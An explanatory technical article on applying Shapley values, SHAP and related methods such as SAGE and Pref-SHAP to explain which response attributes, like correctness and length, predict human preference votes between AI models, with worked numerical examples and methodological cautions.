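# Using Shapley Values to Find Which Response Attributes Explain Human Preferences Between AI Models

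## Preference votes, response attributes and Shapley values

A preference vote is a person's choice of the better of two responses that AI models wrote to the same prompt. Companies and researchers collect hundreds of thousands of these votes to rank and train language models. A vote records which response the person preferred, but not why. To investigate the reasons, researchers measure attributes of each response, such as correctness, completeness and length, and fit a statistical model that predicts the vote from those measurements. They then divide each prediction among the attributes, mostly using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group achieves together among its members. SHAP is the family of methods that applies this rule to a fitted model.

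### One prompt, two responses, one vote

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known source of votes, a public website where a visitor types any prompt and two models answer side by side under the labels A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, it had gathered about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people on more than 50 models.

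Chiang and colleagues asked voters to compare answers rather than score them because they doubted they could hold so many strangers to one grading rubric. As a result, a vote for A gives almost no information about how good A was. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, model the verdict using the qualities the voter perceives in the two answers, $q_a$ and $q_b$, and the voter's threshold for an acceptable answer, $r$. If both qualities fall below $r$, the voter presses "both are bad"; otherwise the voter picks the answer with the higher quality. These two parts of the verdict can change separately. In fourteen pairs of unchanged models that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, while across unchanged pairs the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

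Suppose model X beats model Y in 65 of 100 decisive votes. X may have been right more often, but it may also have written longer answers with more headings and a warmer tone. Voters choose between whole responses, so the win rate doesn't separate the effects of these attributes. The public log behind the 2026 study covers about 1.8 million Arena battles and lists the models, the vote, the prompt's language and the token counts, but doesn't include the text of any prompt or answer. Readers can learn from it which model won and whether the winner wrote more, but little else about the responses. A raw win rate also depends on the opponents, since Arena deliberately sends more votes to pairs of similar strength.

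People bring three different questions to this kind of data:

- What predicts the vote? Given the measured attributes of two responses, how often can a model pick the winner?
- What does the fitted predictor use? If it favours response A, how much of that comes from correctness and how much from length?
- What would change the vote? If a developer made the same response shorter, would it win more often?

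SHAP shows what the fitted predictor uses. It takes the predictor as given, so it cannot show whether the predictor is any good, and a large share for length does not show that padding wins votes.

### The Bradley–Terry model and log-odds

Before anyone can divide a prediction, the prediction needs a scale on which contributions add up. The standard model for paired comparisons supplies one. Chiang and colleagues credit it to Bradley and Terry (1952). It gives every competitor a strength $\xi$ and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between the two strengths:

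$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

Adding the same constant to every strength changes nothing, so Chiang and colleagues set one model's strength to zero and estimate the others relative to it. Writing $p$ for the chance that A wins and rearranging gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \xi_A - \xi_B$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds that A wins. A log-odds of 1.2 corresponds to odds of $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$, so A wins about 3.3 times for every loss, or 77% of the time. A log-odds of 0 gives A a 50% chance of winning, and −1.2 gives it a 23% chance.

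In a leaderboard, $\xi$ belongs to an AI model as a whole. An analyst of attributes replaces it with something computed from the response itself. Hu, Chau and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values*, set out the general form: a utility function $f$ scores each item from its features, and the log-odds equal $f(x_A) - f(x_B)$. If the utility is a weighted sum, the model becomes

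$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots + w_k d_k$$

where each $d$ is an attribute difference, the score of response A minus the score of response B on that attribute, and each $w$ is a weight that the analyst estimates from the votes. This is still a Bradley–Terry model, with attributes in place of model names.

Any utility of this sort assumes that all responses can be ranked from worst to best. Hu and colleagues point out that real preferences often violate this assumption, because people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. They therefore also consider a more flexible function that takes both items together and only has to reverse its sign when the items are swapped. This flexibility makes the predictor harder to interpret. In a weighted sum, an attribute's weight shows its role, but if a predictor lets length count for less when the answer is wrong, length has no single weight,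 and the analyst needs another way to measure how much it contributed.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. It applies to a cooperative game, which consists of a set of players and a function $v$ that gives the worth of every group they could form. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) give an everyday example in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. A company's profit on a given day depends on which employees come to work, and someone who knows the profit for every possible set of employees wants to split the full-staff profit fairly. This is difficult because an employee's contribution depends on who else is there; a second accountant, for example, adds less than the first.

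Shapley's answer averages over the company each player might keep. For player $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ players,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the amount $i$ adds on joining group $S$, and the fraction is the weight of that group. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley puts the players in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and defines the value as the expected amount a player adds to those who came before. The weight is the probability that exactly the players in $S$ come before $i$.

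This average is preferable to others because it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Serrano (2007) lists the axioms and states this result, Shapley's theorem, in *Cooperative Games*. With attributes as the players and the predicted log-odds as the worth, the axioms are as follows.

- Efficiency: the attributes' shares add up to the whole difference between the prediction with every attribute known and the prediction with none known.
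- Symmetry: two attributes that add the same amount to every group of other attributes receive equal shares.
- Null player: an attribute that never changes the prediction, whatever else is known, receives zero.
- Additivity: if a prediction is the sum of two smaller predictions, an attribute's share in it is the sum of its shares in the two.

Some texts, including Shapley's own introduction, count three axioms. They need no separate null-player axiom because the original efficiency axiom already covers players who contribute nothing, as Sobolev's entry *Shapley value* in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* shows.

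Serrano regards additivity as the axiom that has the least to do with fairness, a mathematical convenience that keeps the solution simple to compute. Young proved in 1985 that additivity and the null-player axiom can be replaced by the requirement that a player's share depend only on what that player adds to each group. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies this requirement along with efficiency and symmetry.

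One of Serrano's examples illustrates the axioms and shows that the Shapley value measures what a player changes, regardless of the player's size. A parliament of 100 seats decides by simple majority. Two parties hold 46 seats each, one holds 5, and three hold one seat each. Any two of the three largest parties can pass a law, while the one-seat parties can never turn a losing group into a winning one. The Shapley value therefore gives a third of the power to each of the three largest parties, including the one with 5 seats, and none to the others.

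### A worked example with three attributes

Suppose response A is more correct, more complete and longer than response B. Let C, K and L stand for the attributes correctness, completeness and length, and let $v(S)$ be the log-odds of a win for A that the predictor computes from only the attributes in $S$.

| Known attributes | Log-odds that A wins |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| C | 0.8 |
| K | 0.6 |
| L | 0.4 |
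| C and K | 1.1 |
| C and L | 1.0 |
| K and L | 0.7 |
| C, K and L | 1.2 |

A has a 50% chance of winning when no attributes are known and a 77% chance when all of them are. Correctness alone is worth 0.8 and completeness alone 0.6, but together they are worth 1.1 rather than 1.4 because they overlap. The Shapley value determines how much of the shared part is credited to each attribute.

Three attributes can arrive in six orders. The table follows correctness through all of them.

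| Order of arrival | Known before C arrives | What C adds |
|---|---|---|
| C, K, L | nothing | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 |
| C, L, K | nothing | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 |
| K, C, L | K | 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5 |
| L, C, K | L | 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| K, L, C | K and L | 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 |
| L, K, C | K and L | 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 |

The six additions for correctness sum to 3.7, so its Shapley value is 3.7/6, or 0.617. The formula gives the same number by summing over groups instead of orders. Its weights are 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one and 1/3 for the group of two, so the value for correctness is 0.8/3 + 0.5/6 + 0.6/6 + 0.5/3 = 0.617. The same procedure gives 2.2/6, or 0.367, for completeness and 1.3/6, or 0.217, for length. The three values sum to 1.2, as efficiency requires, and their shares of that total are about 51%, 31% and 18%.

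In the same example, two simpler scoring methods fail to add up to the predictor's total of 1.2. Scoring each attribute by what it achieves alone gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which total 1.8 because they count the overlap between attributes more than once. Scoring each by what the predictor loses without it gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which total 0.8 and leave a third of the prediction unattributed. Adding the attributes in a single order and scoring each by what it adds does give a total of 1.2, but the individual scores depend on the order. Length scores 0.4 if it is added first and 0.1 if it is added last.

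The shares add up in log-odds, but they do not convert into fixed numbers of percentage points. Starting from an even contest, length's share of 0.217 raises A's chance of winning by 5.4 points, from 50% to 55.4%. Added after the other two shares, it raises the chance by 4.1 points, from 72.8% to 76.9%. Readers therefore need to know which scale the analyst used before they interpret a SHAP value as points of win rate.

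### From players in a game to inputs of a model

The example took the eight numbers as given, but a fitted predictor does not come with such a table. Chen, Covert and colleagues stress that someone has to define a cooperative game from the machine learning model. The model's inputs are treated as the players, an analogy that Hu and colleagues credit to Štrumbelj and Kononenko.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave the approach its name and its present form in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They define the worth of a set of inputs as the model's expected output when only those inputs are known. With none known, this is the average prediction, which they call the base value. With all known, it is the prediction itself. A SHAP value is an input's Shapley value in this game, so the values lead from the base value to the prediction:

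$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M$$

In the three-attribute comparison, this is 1.2 = 0 + 0.617 + 0.367 + 0.217, up to rounding. To compute the intermediate values, software has to fill in the attributes it treats as unknown, which it can do in more than one way.

Lundberg and Lee restate the uniqueness argument in terms of models. Their first property, local accuracy, is the equation above. The second, missingness, requires an absent input to have a share of zero. The third, consistency, requires that an input's share not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other inputs. They prove that among explanations that add up one number per input, only Shapley values have all three properties.

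Consistency is easy to violate. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, examine an older heuristic for decision trees that assigns credit along the path an example takes through the tree, which amounts to using a single order of arrival. When a tree requires several conditions to hold at once, every condition deserves the same credit, but the heuristic gave much less to those near the top of the tree. Changing a model to make an input more important could lower that input's credit.

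Averaging over all orders solves this problem but requires evaluating many groups of attributes. Three attributes make 8 groups, and twenty make more than a million. Lundberg and Lee approximate the values for any model by sampling groups. For models built from decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues found an algorithm that computes the exact values in time that doesn't grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If the model is a weighted sum of independent inputs, the SHAP value of an input is its weight times the input's difference from its average. In preference data where responses are randomly labeled A or B, the average attribute difference is close to zero, so the SHAP value is approximately the weight times the attribute difference. With a weight of 0.3 per point of correctness, a response that is two points more correct gains 0.6 in log-odds.

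Unlike an ordinary prediction, a comparison involves each attribute twice, once for each response. Hu and colleagues warn against giving SHAP both sets of scores as separate inputs, because each attribute then gets two values, which can differ merely with the order of the responses. Their method, Pref-SHAP, adds or removes an attribute for both responses at once, so each attribute has one value, which changes sign when the responses are swapped. A predictor that takes attribute differences as inputs also yields one value per attribute, but that value simply changes sign only if the predictor treats the two positions alike.

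Shapley values explain the predictor, which can differ considerably from the process it imitates even when there is plenty of data. Lundberg and colleagues showed this in a simulation. They generated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, then fitted a linear model that also had access to irrelevant features. Once the true relationship became moderately nonlinear, the model began to put weight on the irrelevant features. An exact explanation of that model would include those weights, and would mislead anyone who took it for a description of the outcome.

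### One comparison and many

A local explanation gives each attribute a SHAP value for a single comparison. A positive value pushes the prediction towards A, and a negative value pushes it towards B. This is useful for questions such as why the predictor expected a particular answer to lose.

A global summary usually averages the absolute SHAP values of each attribute over many comparisons, because positive and negative values would otherwise cancel. Suppose correctness has SHAP values of +0.6, −0.5 and +0.1 in three comparisons. The signs differ only because the more correct response was on the left twice and on the right once, but the plain average is 0.07, which would suggest that correctness hardly matters. The mean absolute SHAP value is (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.4, and analysts rank attributes by that figure.

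In SHAP's global bar plot, each bar shows an attribute's mean absolute Shapley value over the given samples, according to the documentation page *bar plot*. A long bar for length therefore means that length moves the predictions a lot, but it does not show whether the predictor favours long or short responses. The software can also draw a separate bar for each subgroup, which would let an analyst compare coding prompts with requests for advice. Given a single comparison, the same function plots that comparison's signed values, which do show direction.

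A beeswarm plot has a row for each attribute and shows each comparison as a dot in that row. As SHAP's *beeswarm plot* page explains, the dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, its colour is the value of the input, and dots pile up where many comparisons have similar SHAP values. On a row for length difference, red dots would be comparisons in which A was much longer than B, and blue dots those in which A was much shorter. Red on the right and blue on the left means that greater length raises a response's predicted chance of being preferred. Red dots on both sides mean that extra length helps in some comparisons and hurts in others, depending on the other attributes. A bar plot would not distinguish these two patterns, because both would appear as a long bar.

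By default, both plots show only about ten attributes, ordered by mean absolute value, so rare events appear near the bottom or not at all. According to the documentation, the beeswarm's ordering favours broad average impact over rare but large impacts. For example, a dangerous error might separate the two responses in one comparison out of a hundred and shift the log-odds by 3 when it does, while length shifts them by 0.2 every time. The error averages 0.03 and ranks far below length, although in the one comparison where it occurs it is enough to turn an even contest into a 95% chance that the other response is preferred. Sorting by the largest absolute value puts the error first.

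## From a table of votes to an attribution

To explain votes with SHAP, researchers build a table with one row per comparison, fit a preference predictor to it, and compute Shapley values for the predictor. Each step requires an assumption about the votes or the responses, and several of these assumptions can change which attribute ranks first. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to votes from Chatbot Arena and from MT-Bench, a small benchmark of multi-turn questions. The paper studied rationales, the step-by-step explanations that models write to reach an answer.

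### Choosing and scoring the attributes

Li and colleagues took twelve attributes from earlier research on rationales, including correctness, completeness, conciseness, repetition and plausibility, which they define as sounding right regardless of truth. They used GPT-4o to select 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from the Arena data. SHAP divides a prediction only among the inputs it receives, so using a fixed list means assuming that it includes whatever influenced the voters. If voters like a friendly tone but nobody measured tone, tone gets no credit, and some of the credit it should have received goes to measured attributes that tend to accompany it.

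The list can also come from the votes themselves. In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, a language model looks for concepts that distinguish the chosen responses from the rejected ones. This may reveal attributes that no researcher thought of, but the analyst has to find the concepts in one set of votes and test them on another. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) instead applies SHAP to individual words. For one pair of responses to a person who wrote about feeling better when drunk, the word "alcohol" received a value of +0.72 and "mindfulness" +0.29. These values show which words affected a classifier's output for one text, but they are hard to average over many prompts. The word "alcohol" rarely appears in answers to coding questions, whereas every answer has a length and a degree of correctness.

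Software can count words and headings exactly, but scoring correctness requires judgement. Li and colleagues first tried ROSCOE, a set of automatic metrics, and found its scores noisy and very sensitive to the style of the rationale. They then used three LLM judges. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored from 0 to 1, and the open model OLMo 32B scored from 0 to 10. For each prompt, the judge received one question and one rationale and had to give all twelve scores at once. The prompts defined the top score as the best even for faults, so a high repetition score in the SHAP plot means that the rationale repeats itself little.

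Scoring assumes that a given score means the same thing for both responses. Scoring them separately helps because the judge never sees which response is on the left. However, *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, notes that language models grading responses one at a time often give similar responses identical scores. It therefore has the models compare responses side by side, and it repeats each comparison with the positions swapped because models tend to favour one position. Identical scores set the attribute difference to zero in close comparisons, so the predictor has to credit those votes to something else. This can make an attribute look less important than it is, as can errors in the scores.

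### Attribute differences

An example from the public dataset PRISM, given in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), shows what one row of the table looks like. A person asked who the South African president is. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma", while the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The person preferred the second answer.

| Attribute | Response A | Response B | Difference (A − B) |
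|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (1 = yes) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Number of words | 2 | 33 | −31 |
| Advises checking sources (1 = yes) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Any of the three differences could account for this vote. A predictor can separate their effects only if other rows combine the attributes differently, such as in short correct answers and long wrong ones.

An analyst who subtracts one response's score from the other's assumes that a given gap means the same thing everywhere on the scale. This is doubtful for word counts, since 31 extra words transform a two-word answer but barely change a 600-word one. Taking the difference between the logarithms of the two lengths solves this problem.

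Subtraction also removes everything the two responses have in common. This helps with prompt difficulty, which affects both responses, but it also hides whether both score high or low on an attribute. Two correct answers and two wrong ones both have a correctness difference of zero, so the predictor cannot learn whether length matters more when both answers are correct. An analyst who suspects it does can add the pair's average correctness and let it change the weight on length. The regression in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* treats subject matter similarly, with general effects shared across eight domains and further effects specific to each.

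### Ties

A predictor of which response wins has no obvious way to handle ties. The simplest option is to drop them, as Hu and colleagues do in their method for explaining preferences, although they note that a different likelihood function could include them. Dropping ties means the predictor describes only votes that had a winner.

Another option is to count a tie as half a win for each side. Logistic regression chooses the weights that make the recorded votes most probable, so a win for A contributes $\log p$ to the total and a win for B contributes $\log(1-p)$. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a method that gives a tie the average of the two:

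$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log p + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p)$$

This is highest at $p = 0.5$, so ties pull the prediction towards 0.5. For example, suppose response A is one point more correct in 100 comparisons, and that A wins 50, B wins 20 and 30 are ties. If the analyst drops the ties, the weight for correctness is $\log(50/20) = 0.92$. Counting each tie as half a win for each response gives $\log(65/35) = 0.62$, about a third lower. If ties are equally common for every attribute, the ranking of attributes may not change. But if voters often call a tie when only the length differs, the weight for length shrinks more than the weight for correctness.

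Counting a tie as half a win also assumes that the voter found the two responses equally good. This doesn't fit Arena's "both are bad" button well, because a voter who presses it is judging the quality of both answers, while the attribute differences only record how the answers differ from each other. A model with separate outcomes for ties and for "both are bad" avoids this assumption, but it has several outputs, and each needs its own SHAP values.

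### Swapping A and B

The labels A and B are arbitrary, so exchanging them should reverse the prediction. If $g(A, B)$ is the predicted log-odds that A wins, then

$$g(A, B) = -g(B, A)$$

Hu and colleagues call a function with this property skew-symmetric. If the log-odds are 1.2 in one order, they must be −1.2 in the other. This is appropriate if the side of the screen has no influence on votes, or if the analyst wants to leave that influence out. If voters favour the response on the left, a logistic regression can measure this with an intercept $b$. The log-odds are then $b + w \cdot d$ in one order and $b - w \cdot d$ in the other, which are opposites only if $b$ is zero. Position is then a separate influence on the vote, and no attribute should get credit for it.

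If an analyst skips the subtraction and gives the predictor all of A's scores followed by all of B's, each attribute gets two SHAP values, which depend on the order of the responses. Suppose the predictor adds 0.4 to the log-odds for every hundred words in A and subtracts 0.4 for every hundred in B, and the average response has 200 words. A has 500 words and B has 300. SHAP compares each input with its own average, so A's length receives 0.4 × (5 − 2) = +1.2 and B's length receives −0.4 × (3 − 2) = −0.4. If the analyst swaps the responses, the value for the first response's length falls from +1.2 to +0.4, although neither response has changed.

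If B also has 500 words, the two values are +1.2 and −1.2, even though the responses are equally long and length cannot explain the preference between them. In a set of essay prompts, where both models write long answers, a bar plot would show two long bars for length even if the two answers to each prompt were always equally long.

In this linear example, adding the two values gives the right answer, 0.8 in the first case and 0 in the second. With more flexible predictors, the sum may not be right. Hu and colleagues tried this approach on simulated contests where they knew every trait's importance, and the same trait received very different average values on the left and on the right. Averaging each pair of values still put the traits in the wrong order. The approach also doubles the number of inputs, which squares the number of groups SHAP has to evaluate, from about a thousand to about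 a million for ten attributes.

Using the difference between the two responses on each attribute gives the predictor one input per attribute. In a logistic regression without an intercept, it also guarantees skew-symmetry, because swapping the responses flips the sign of every difference and therefore of the weighted sum. A predictor built from decision trees may not be skew-symmetric even with differences as inputs, because a tree might split the data at "A is more than 50 words longer" without a matching split at "B is more than 50 words longer".

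To correct this, the analyst can add a swapped copy of every row, with the signs of the differences reversed and the vote reversed too. The average difference is then exactly zero for every attribute, A wins exactly half the time, and a logistic regression has no reason to use an intercept. Trees become more nearly symmetric, but not exactly so, because the fitting algorithm adds one split at a time. Averaging the two orders removes what is left. If $h$ is the fitted tree model, the predictor

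$$g(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[h(d) - h(-d)\right]$$

is always skew-symmetric. A model that gives 1.4 in one order and −1.0 in the other becomes a predictor that gives 1.2 and −1.2. The SHAP values follow the same rule, by additivity, if the comparisons that supply the filled-in values also include their swapped copies. Swapped copies contain no new evidence, however, so an analyst who counts them as independent votes will report margins of error that are too small.

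### Fitting the predictor and testing it

A logistic regression gives each attribute one weight that applies to every comparison. Li and colleagues instead used LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors left by the previous ones. This model can represent diminishing returns to length, or a preference for brevity that applies only when both answers are complete. They chose SHAP over simple correlations because it can account for these nonlinear effects and interactions.

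This flexibility also lets the predictor memorise chance patterns in the data, so the analyst has to test it on votes that weren't used to train it. Splitting the votes at random isn't enough if many of them concern the same prompts. Li and colleagues' MT-Bench data, for example, contains only 80 different questions. If votes on one question fall into both the training set and the test set, the predictor can do well by recognising that question's pattern of scores. The analyst should therefore hold out whole prompts and keep each row in the same set as its swapped copy. Even then, the test assumes that future prompts, models and voters will resemble those in the sample.

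Once the predictor has passed this test, the analyst chooses an output scale, normally log-odds, and a background sample of comparisons. SHAP fills in the attributes it treats as unknown with values from this sample. Drawing those values based on the known attributes gives the conditional version of the Shapley value, while drawing them without regard to the known attributes gives the marginal version.

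The background sample determines what a prediction is compared with. Chen and colleagues give the example of an older man's predicted risk of death, which an analyst can explain relative to other older men or to everyone. An analyst can also compare a vote on a coding answer with other coding votes or with all votes.

The last step is to average the absolute SHAP values. Averaging over votes gives every vote equal weight, so someone who voted fifty times counts fifty times as much as someone who voted once. Popular prompts and models also get more weight. An analyst who wants to describe the typical voter can average each person's values first, then average across people.

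### What SHAP computes in a linear predictor

The rule for SHAP values in a weighted sum follows directly from the marginal version, and it shows what a SHAP ranking depends on. Let the predicted log-odds be

$$f(d) = b + w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_k d_k$$

and let $\mu_j$ be the average of attribute difference $j$ in the background sample. When only the attributes in a set $S$ are known, the marginal version replaces the others with values from the background. Because the predictor is linear, this has the same effect as replacing them with their averages:

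$$v(S) = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j d_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j \mu_j$$

When attribute $i$ joins $S$, its term changes from $w_i \mu_i$ to $w_i d_i$ and nothing else changes. The attribute therefore adds the same amount to every group, and the average over all orders is that amount:

$$\phi_i = w_i (d_i - \mu_i)$$

Chen and colleagues give this formula for linear models. Subtracting $\mu_i$ matters if one column of the table systematically differs from the other. Suppose an analyst always puts the stronger model in column A, and A's answers score 0.2 higher for correctness on average. In a comparison where the gap is exactly 0.2, correctness gets a SHAP value of zero, even though it raises the predicted chance that A wins. Including swapped copies prevents this by making the average gap zero, so that $\phi_i = w_i d_i$. For a linear predictor, it then makes no difference whether the background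 is the coding votes or all votes, because the average is zero in both.

Taking absolute values and averaging over the comparisons gives

$$\text{mean } |\phi_i| = |w_i| \times \text{mean } |d_i|$$

An attribute's rank thus depends on both how strongly the predictor responds to a gap of a given size and how large the gaps are in the data. The table gives an example with two attributes, using the same predictor on two different sets of comparisons.

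| Comparisons | Attribute | Coefficient | Average gap | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar models | Correctness | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Similar models | Length | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Strong against weak | Correctness | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Strong against weak | Length | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

Among similar models, length ranks first even though its coefficient is half that of correctness, because the models differ a lot in length and are nearly equal in correctness. When strong models face weak ones, the gap in correctness is four times as large and correctness ranks first, although the voters' tastes are the same. Arena tends to pair models of similar strength, so the gaps in correctness are probably small there, and a low rank for correctness would not show that voters care little about it.

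The product has an advantage over the coefficient alone because it does not depend on the unit of measurement. If a judge scores from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, the coefficient per point becomes ten times smaller and the gap ten times larger, so the SHAP value stays the same. Standardising the attributes before fitting also makes their coefficients comparable, but the coefficients then depend on the spread of the data, so they rank attributes in much the same way as SHAP does. Reporting the coefficient, the average gap and their product shows readers why an attribute ranks where it does.

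Tree-based predictors have no single coefficient for each attribute, so the product formula does not apply to them exactly. Their attributions still depend on each attribute's spread. If the two responses never differ on an attribute, that attribute cannot explain why predictions differ, even if voters would care about it if it varied.

### Dividing a prediction and dividing accuracy

SHAP values depend on the predictor's output, not the votes, so an attribute can have a large mean absolute SHAP value while making the predictions worse. Suppose a predictor has learned to favor exclamation marks because of a chance pattern in its training data, and they add 0.5 to the log-odds for A in each of two new comparisons. If A wins the first and loses the second, the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.5, even though the attribute moved the prediction toward the winner in only one of them.

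Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed a method called SAGE for questions about accuracy. It uses the same Shapley formula with a different worth for each group of attributes, namely the amount by which knowing the group reduces the predictor's error:

$$v(S) = \text{loss of the average prediction} - \text{loss when only } S \text{ is known}$$

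For votes, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual result. A 50% prediction has a loss of 0.693. If exclamation marks are the only attribute, the log-odds of 0.5 give A a 62% chance of winning, so the loss falls by 0.219 in the comparison that A wins and rises by 0.281 in the one that A loses. The SAGE value is the average reduction in loss, −0.031, so the predictor would do slightly better without this attribute. If A had won three times out of four, the value would have been +0.094.

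SAGE values add up to the predictor's total improvement over the average prediction, so readers can see how much improvement there was to divide. They can't see this in a chart where the mean absolute SHAP values add up to 100%. In their comparison of methods, Covert and colleagues mark mean absolute SHAP as unrelated to performance gains. They also show that a SAGE value is the average of an input's SHAP values when SHAP explains the loss instead of the prediction.

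One of their tests shows how SAGE values can expose a fault in the data. They took a model that predicted the results of a bank's marketing campaign and shifted the month by one in the test data. The SAGE value for the month fell far below its value in the correct data. If an LLM judge changed how it scored completeness, a preference predictor could lose accuracy in the same way, and the SAGE value for completeness would reflect the loss. The mean absolute SHAP value might not, because it doesn't depend on whether the predictions are correct.

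An older approach divides up R-squared, the share of the variation in an outcome that a linear regression accounts for. Covert and colleagues discuss a version called Shapley Net Effects, which fits a separate linear model for every combination of inputs. If R-squared is 0.20 with correctness alone, 0.10 with length alone, and 0.24 with both, then correctness adds 0.20 when it enters first and 0.14 when it enters second. Its share is the average, 0.17, and length's share is 0.07. With twenty attributes, this method requires more than a million regressions. SAGE avoids the refitting by using one predictor throughout, so its results describe that predictor. Shares of R-squared instead describe how much information about the votes a linear model could extract from each attribute.

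The three measures therefore answer different questions:

- Mean absolute SHAP: how far does this attribute move the predictor's output?
- SAGE: how much of the predictor's accuracy comes from this attribute?
- Shapley shares of R-squared: how much of the variation in votes does this attribute account for in linear models fitted to the data?

None of them shows which attributes to keep in a shorter list. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns against using a global Shapley score to select attributes, citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen which show that the Shapley axioms do not guarantee a good selection. To choose a list, an analyst should compare the held-out accuracy of the candidates directly.

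### Cyclic preferences

The procedure so far assigns a SHAP value to each attribute difference. An alternative is to fit a utility function $f$, compute SHAP values for each response's score, and subtract B's values from A's. Because SHAP values are additive, these differences sum to $f(A) - f(B)$, the predicted log-odds. If the utility is linear, the attribute averages cancel and each attribute again receives its coefficient times the attribute difference.

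This works as long as one score per response can describe the votes. Consider three responses to the same prompt and a voter who chooses whichever response is better on at least two of three attributes.

| Response | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

X beats Y on correctness and completeness, Y beats Z on correctness and clarity, and Z beats X on completeness and clarity. The voter applies the same sensible rule each time, but the preferences form a cycle, which no utility function can reproduce.

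If these three votes are all the data, every response has won once and lost once, so the best-fitting utility gives all three the same score. It predicts a 50% chance in each comparison, even though the voter's choice is certain. Subtracting Y's explanation from X's then gives attributions that sum to zero, and if the utility is linear, every attribute receives exactly zero. This result describes the utility function correctly but can't explain why X beat Y, because the utility function doesn't contain that information.

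A predictor that takes both responses can represent the rule by comparing them on each attribute and counting the results. The Shapley values for X's win over Y would then be positive for correctness and completeness and negative for clarity. Trees fitted to attribute differences can also represent this particular cycle, because the rule depends only on the signs of the differences.

### Pref-SHAP

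Hu and colleagues designed Pref-SHAP for preferences that may contain cycles. Its predictor is a skew-symmetric function $g$ of two items, which they fit by logistic regression with a kernel, a function $k$ that measures how similar two items are. To compare one contest, $a$ against $b$, with another, $c$ against $d$, they use

$$k_E\bigl((a,b),(c,d)\bigr) = k(a,c)\,k(b,d) - k(a,d)\,k(b,c)$$

The first product is large when the two left items resemble each other and the two right items do too. The second is large when each pair's left item resembles the other pair's right item. The known contest then counts as evidence for the opposite result. Swapping $a$ and $b$ reverses the sign, so every prediction built from these similarities is skew-symmetric. With a suitable $k$, the method can approximate any bounded, continuous skew-symmetric function as closely as required. A difference between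 two utilities is a special case of a skew-symmetric function.

To explain a prediction, Pref-SHAP defines the worth of a set of attributes $S$ as the expected value of $g$ when those attributes are known for both items:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,g(X^A, X^B) \;\middle|\; X^A_S = x^A_S,\; X^B_S = x^B_S\,\right]$$

The method fills in each item's unknown attributes separately, using values likely given that item's known attributes, although Hu and colleagues note that a marginal version would work the same way. With no attributes known, the two items are interchangeable and the worth is zero. With all attributes known, the worth is the predicted log-odds. If $g$ is a difference between two utilities, its Shapley values equal the difference between the Shapley values for the two utilities.

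A second value function handles context, such as a tennis court's surface or a shopper's age. It keeps both items fixed and treats some of the context as unknown. For votes on AI responses, the context might be the prompt's subject or the voter's language.

Hu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated matches with a known rule. They created 1,000 items, assigned each at random to one of three clusters, and gave each four random numerical traits. In matches within a cluster, the item with the higher value for the first trait won. A different trait decided matches between each pair of clusters, so the trait that decided matches between clusters 1 and 2 was irrelevant when cluster 3 was involved. They then ran 40,000 matches between random pairs of items.

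They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a predictor assigns a higher chance of winning to a randomly chosen win than to a randomly chosen loss. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The general predictor reached 0.98 and the utility model 0.71. A utility can capture that an item with high values on its relevant traits wins more often, but it has to reward all of those traits in every match.

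The explanations differed accordingly. About a third of the matches were within a cluster and about two ninths were between each pair of clusters, so the first trait should rank highest and the other three should be roughly equal. Pref-SHAP ranked them this way, and it also identified the one trait that decided matches between the first two clusters. The utility explanations did neither, and they also failed in a second simulation, where only the first two of ten features mattered.

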